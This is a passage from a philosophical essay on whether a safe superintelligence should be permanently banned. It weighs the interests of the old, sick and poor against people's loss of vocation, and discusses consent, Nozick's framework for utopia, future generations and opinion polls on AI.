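Voorhoeve restricts his argument to naturally occurring harms, which include disease, but the loss of purpose would come from something people built. Anyone who thinks we have a stronger duty not to cause harm than to prevent it will therefore give the historian's claim extra weight. But that extra weight would have to be very large for the claim to outweigh deaths.

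### The old, the sick and the poor

People would also disagree about timing. Bostrom argues that, other things equal, the launch date that is in the interest of people who are old, sick, poor or miserable is earlier than the one for people who are comfortable and secure. The old and the sick can't wait long, and people whose lives are bad have less to lose and more to gain. He notes that people may not want what is in their interest, for example because they have different beliefs about AI.

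His argument concerns a risky launch, and some of it changes if superintelligence would be safe. The sick would no longer have to gamble. But the young also have a strong interest in somebody building it eventually, since they will grow old. An eighty-five-year-old would probably die before a launch planned for 2045, whereas a child would live to benefit from it, so a permanent ban would take more years of life from the child. Old and young therefore have more reason to disagree about when to build superintelligence than about whether to ban it forever.

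Many people think a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. Suppose a patient has two good years left without superintelligence and forty with it. A researcher has forty years either way, but superintelligence would end her vocation and make each year worth only 60 per cent as much. The patient gains 38 good years, and the researcher loses the equivalent of 16. If we add these up, a ban is better when more than about 2.4 researchers would lose their vocations for each patient saved. One way to favour the worse off is to take the square root of each person's total before adding. The patient then gains √40 − √2, or about 4.9, and the researcher loses √40 − √24, or about 1.4. The ban is now better only when more than about 3.4 researchers would lose their vocations for each patient saved.

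The weighting helps the patient because she would otherwise have so little. How much it helps old people in general depends on who counts as badly off. The old are worst off if we count the years people have left, and the young are if we count the years they have already lived, but Bostrom rejects the second measure. He imagines a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old who will both die at thirty, and a single dose of a therapy that would let one of them live to fifty. He doubts that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim just for having lived fewer years. It seems better to compare whole lifespans, and Bostrom thinks that in rich countries the shortest may belong to people now around eighty, who missed the medical progress that the young can expect.

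The poor are a less clear case. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years longer in the richest countries than in the poorest. The gap in average remaining years is much smaller, because poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom thinks it still exists. So prioritarian weighting would favour the poor if the new treatments reached them. If Gallup's findings on purpose are a guide, the poor may also have more meaning to lose, though machines need not threaten the meaning that comes from religion.

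Voorhoeve points out that prioritarians still add up small losses. If enough people each stood to lose a little, a prioritarian would have to let the patient die. Someone who finds that unacceptable can, like Voorhoeve, combine extra weight for the worse off with a rule about which claims are relevant.

### Who may choose for everyone

A ban and a launch would each impose one way of life on billions of people. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's paper on timing doesn't mention consent. He would like informed consent from the people affected, but he concedes that requiring it from everyone would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

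Haggstrom is worried about extinction, and the case for consent is weaker without that risk. Printing and the railways ended many vocations, and nobody held a world vote on them. But scribes could find other work that people needed, and a superintelligence might leave very little such work. If a change is that hard to escape, it seems reasonable to ask people first.

A permanent ban needs consent for the same reason. A patient who would have lived without the ban can complain that nobody asked her. If we required unanimity for both choices, neither could go ahead, and whatever happened in the meantime would happen without unanimous consent. Thomas Nagel worried about a similar problem with aid to the poor. He argued that in the present state of the world, any principle may ask too much or too little of the affluent, so someone could reasonably reject each one.

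A majority vote would settle the matter, but it might not be fair. Sick people are a minority of voters at any given time, and infants, who have the most years to lose, cannot vote. People whose lives centre on research are also a minority. Constitutions often protect minorities by giving them rights, and here patients have a better claim to one than researchers do. A right not to be prevented from getting treatment is fairly easy to justify, but a right to be needed is harder to justify because it would oblige other people to go on needing you.

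### Communities that choose for themselves

Perhaps nobody has to choose for everyone. "A Framework for Utopia", the last chapter of Nozick's defence of a minimal state, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), defines utopia as the best world we can imagine. Nozick asks us to suppose that people could create any world by imagining it. They would settle only in a world that none of its members wanted to leave for another. There would be many such worlds, since people value different things or give the same things different weights. John Danaher's post *What is Utopia?* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2016) calls this arrangement a "meta-utopia". In the real world, it would be a framework in which people form, join and leave communities.

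On this plan, some regions could use superintelligence and others could keep it out. The Amish in the United States already do something similar. They refuse to own cars or connect their homes to the electricity grid, but most go to a hospital when seriously ill. A community of scholars could likewise forbid machine-written history but import medicines developed with superintelligence. Essential Scholars (2023), an account of Nozick's ideas, lists as one advantage of such a framework that people can leave communities that turn out badly.

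This might satisfy someone who only wants to live among people who do their own work, but it would not satisfy someone who objects to superintelligence existing at all. Bader explains in *The framework for utopia* that the framework can satisfy everyone's preferences about their own community, but not about how other people live. Nozick distinguished communities that tolerate others from "missionary" ones, which want to persuade everybody, and "imperialist" ones, which are willing to use force. The framework lets imperialists live as they like but stops them from imposing their way of life on others, and a worldwide ban on superintelligence would count as doing that.

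A supporter of the ban can answer, using the availability argument, that other people's machine changes her life whatever her own community's laws say. Bader notes that real communities, unlike imagined worlds, affect one another. We let a town object to smoke from its neighbour's factory, and she could say that knowledge of the machine crosses the border too. But almost anything other people do can discourage us if we know about it, so a community that prized arranged marriage could make the same complaint about love matches in the community next door.

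Leaving a community is also hard. Bader points out that people may stay only because moving is too hard, so their staying doesn't show that they like it best. A scholar who left a region without superintelligence would have to leave her friends, and a sick man who left for treatment might have to leave his family. Danaher adds that we should ask where people's preferences came from. He imagines a woman who wants to be a dancer because her mother drilled the ambition into her. Children would also grow up on each side of the border, and their satisfaction with their own side would prove little about which was better.

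Nozick's framework isn't neutral either. Once one region has superintelligence, all the others depend on that region's restraint. Bader says that any such framework imposes its ideals on people who would prefer a different framework. In practice, Nozick's would amount to launching superintelligence with exemptions. That would still be much better for people who want to work and be left alone than a launch without exemptions.

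Ramsahoye connects Nozick's framework with "viatopia", a recent idea about advanced AI from William MacAskill and Forethought. Viatopia is a state of society in which many different moral points of view can flourish. That aim counts against a permanent ban and against any launch that would leave objectors nowhere to go.

### People not yet born

About 130 million babies are born each year. At that rate, as many people will be born in the next sixty-odd years as are alive now, and none of them can vote today. People alive today would be deciding for them whether to live in a world where machines can do most things better than people, or to do without whatever only superintelligence could have found.

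Later generations could repeal a ban on superintelligence more easily than they could undo its launch, though a repeal would come too late for people who had died in the meantime. Thomas Jefferson proposed to James Madison in 1789 that laws should lapse after nineteen years, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. A ban that expired unless each generation renewed it would bind people much less than a permanent one.

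Whether anyone could repeal a ban depends partly on how it began. Bostrom compares three kinds of pause. A leading company's pause ends by itself, because the company will start again once its rivals catch up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it comes from a political movement that has made the idea of superintelligence shameful. An international prohibition is the most likely to become permanent, because strict worldwide enforcement would leave nowhere for development to continue. He also fears that the enforcers could become a global tyranny. A loosely enforced ban would avoid that, but would leave development to secret programmes and the least cooperative states.

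Future people are also hard to fit into a theory built on individual complaints. The choice between banning and launching superintelligence would affect who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations the two futures would contain entirely different people. Someone born under a ban could not say that she would have been better off without it, because without it she would never have existed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It doesn't follow that we may ignore her, since we can still ask whether a person with a painful disease would have good reason to reject a rule that stopped earlier generations from looking for a cure, and whether a person with nothing useful to do would have good reason to reject a launch.

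### What the public wants

Opinion polls show widespread unease about AI, but most don't show whether people fear being harmed or having nothing worthwhile to do. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 38 per cent felt both equally. People in other countries were generally less worried. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed that spring, a median of 34 per cent were more concerned than excited and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned.

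Some of the questions Pew asked Americans came closer to the meaning-centred objection. Fifty-three per cent thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, while 16 per cent thought it would make them better. Half thought it would damage people's ability to form meaningful relationships. Pew also asked those who rated AI's risks as high to explain why in their own words, and the most common answer, given by 27 per cent, was that AI would weaken human abilities and connections. These worries are still not quite the same as the fear that nobody will need us.

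Americans also seemed to favour limiting AI's role by domain. About two-thirds accepted at least a small role for AI in developing new medicines. A similar share wanted it to have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73 per cent wanted it to have none in advising people about their faith in God.

Poll questions about superintelligence have mostly concerned safety. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults for ControlAI, which campaigns for strict regulation, 60 per cent favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults that autumn and reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should not be made until it is proven safe or controllable, or should never be made. Only 5 per cent wanted fast development without regulation. The 64 per cent includes people who would accept a safe system, so we can't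 use it as evidence of support for a permanent ban. Both organisations were campaigning for the policies that their polls supported.

The institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence* that October. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. People with such different views could sign it partly because it is short and doesn't require them to agree on what superintelligence would be for.

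Even if superintelligence were safe, people who want to go on being needed could withhold the public buy-in that the statement requires for lifting the ban. The statement leaves open how large a majority would be enough and whether one country's public could decide for the others. Such a refusal could last for centuries, but each generation would have to renew it.
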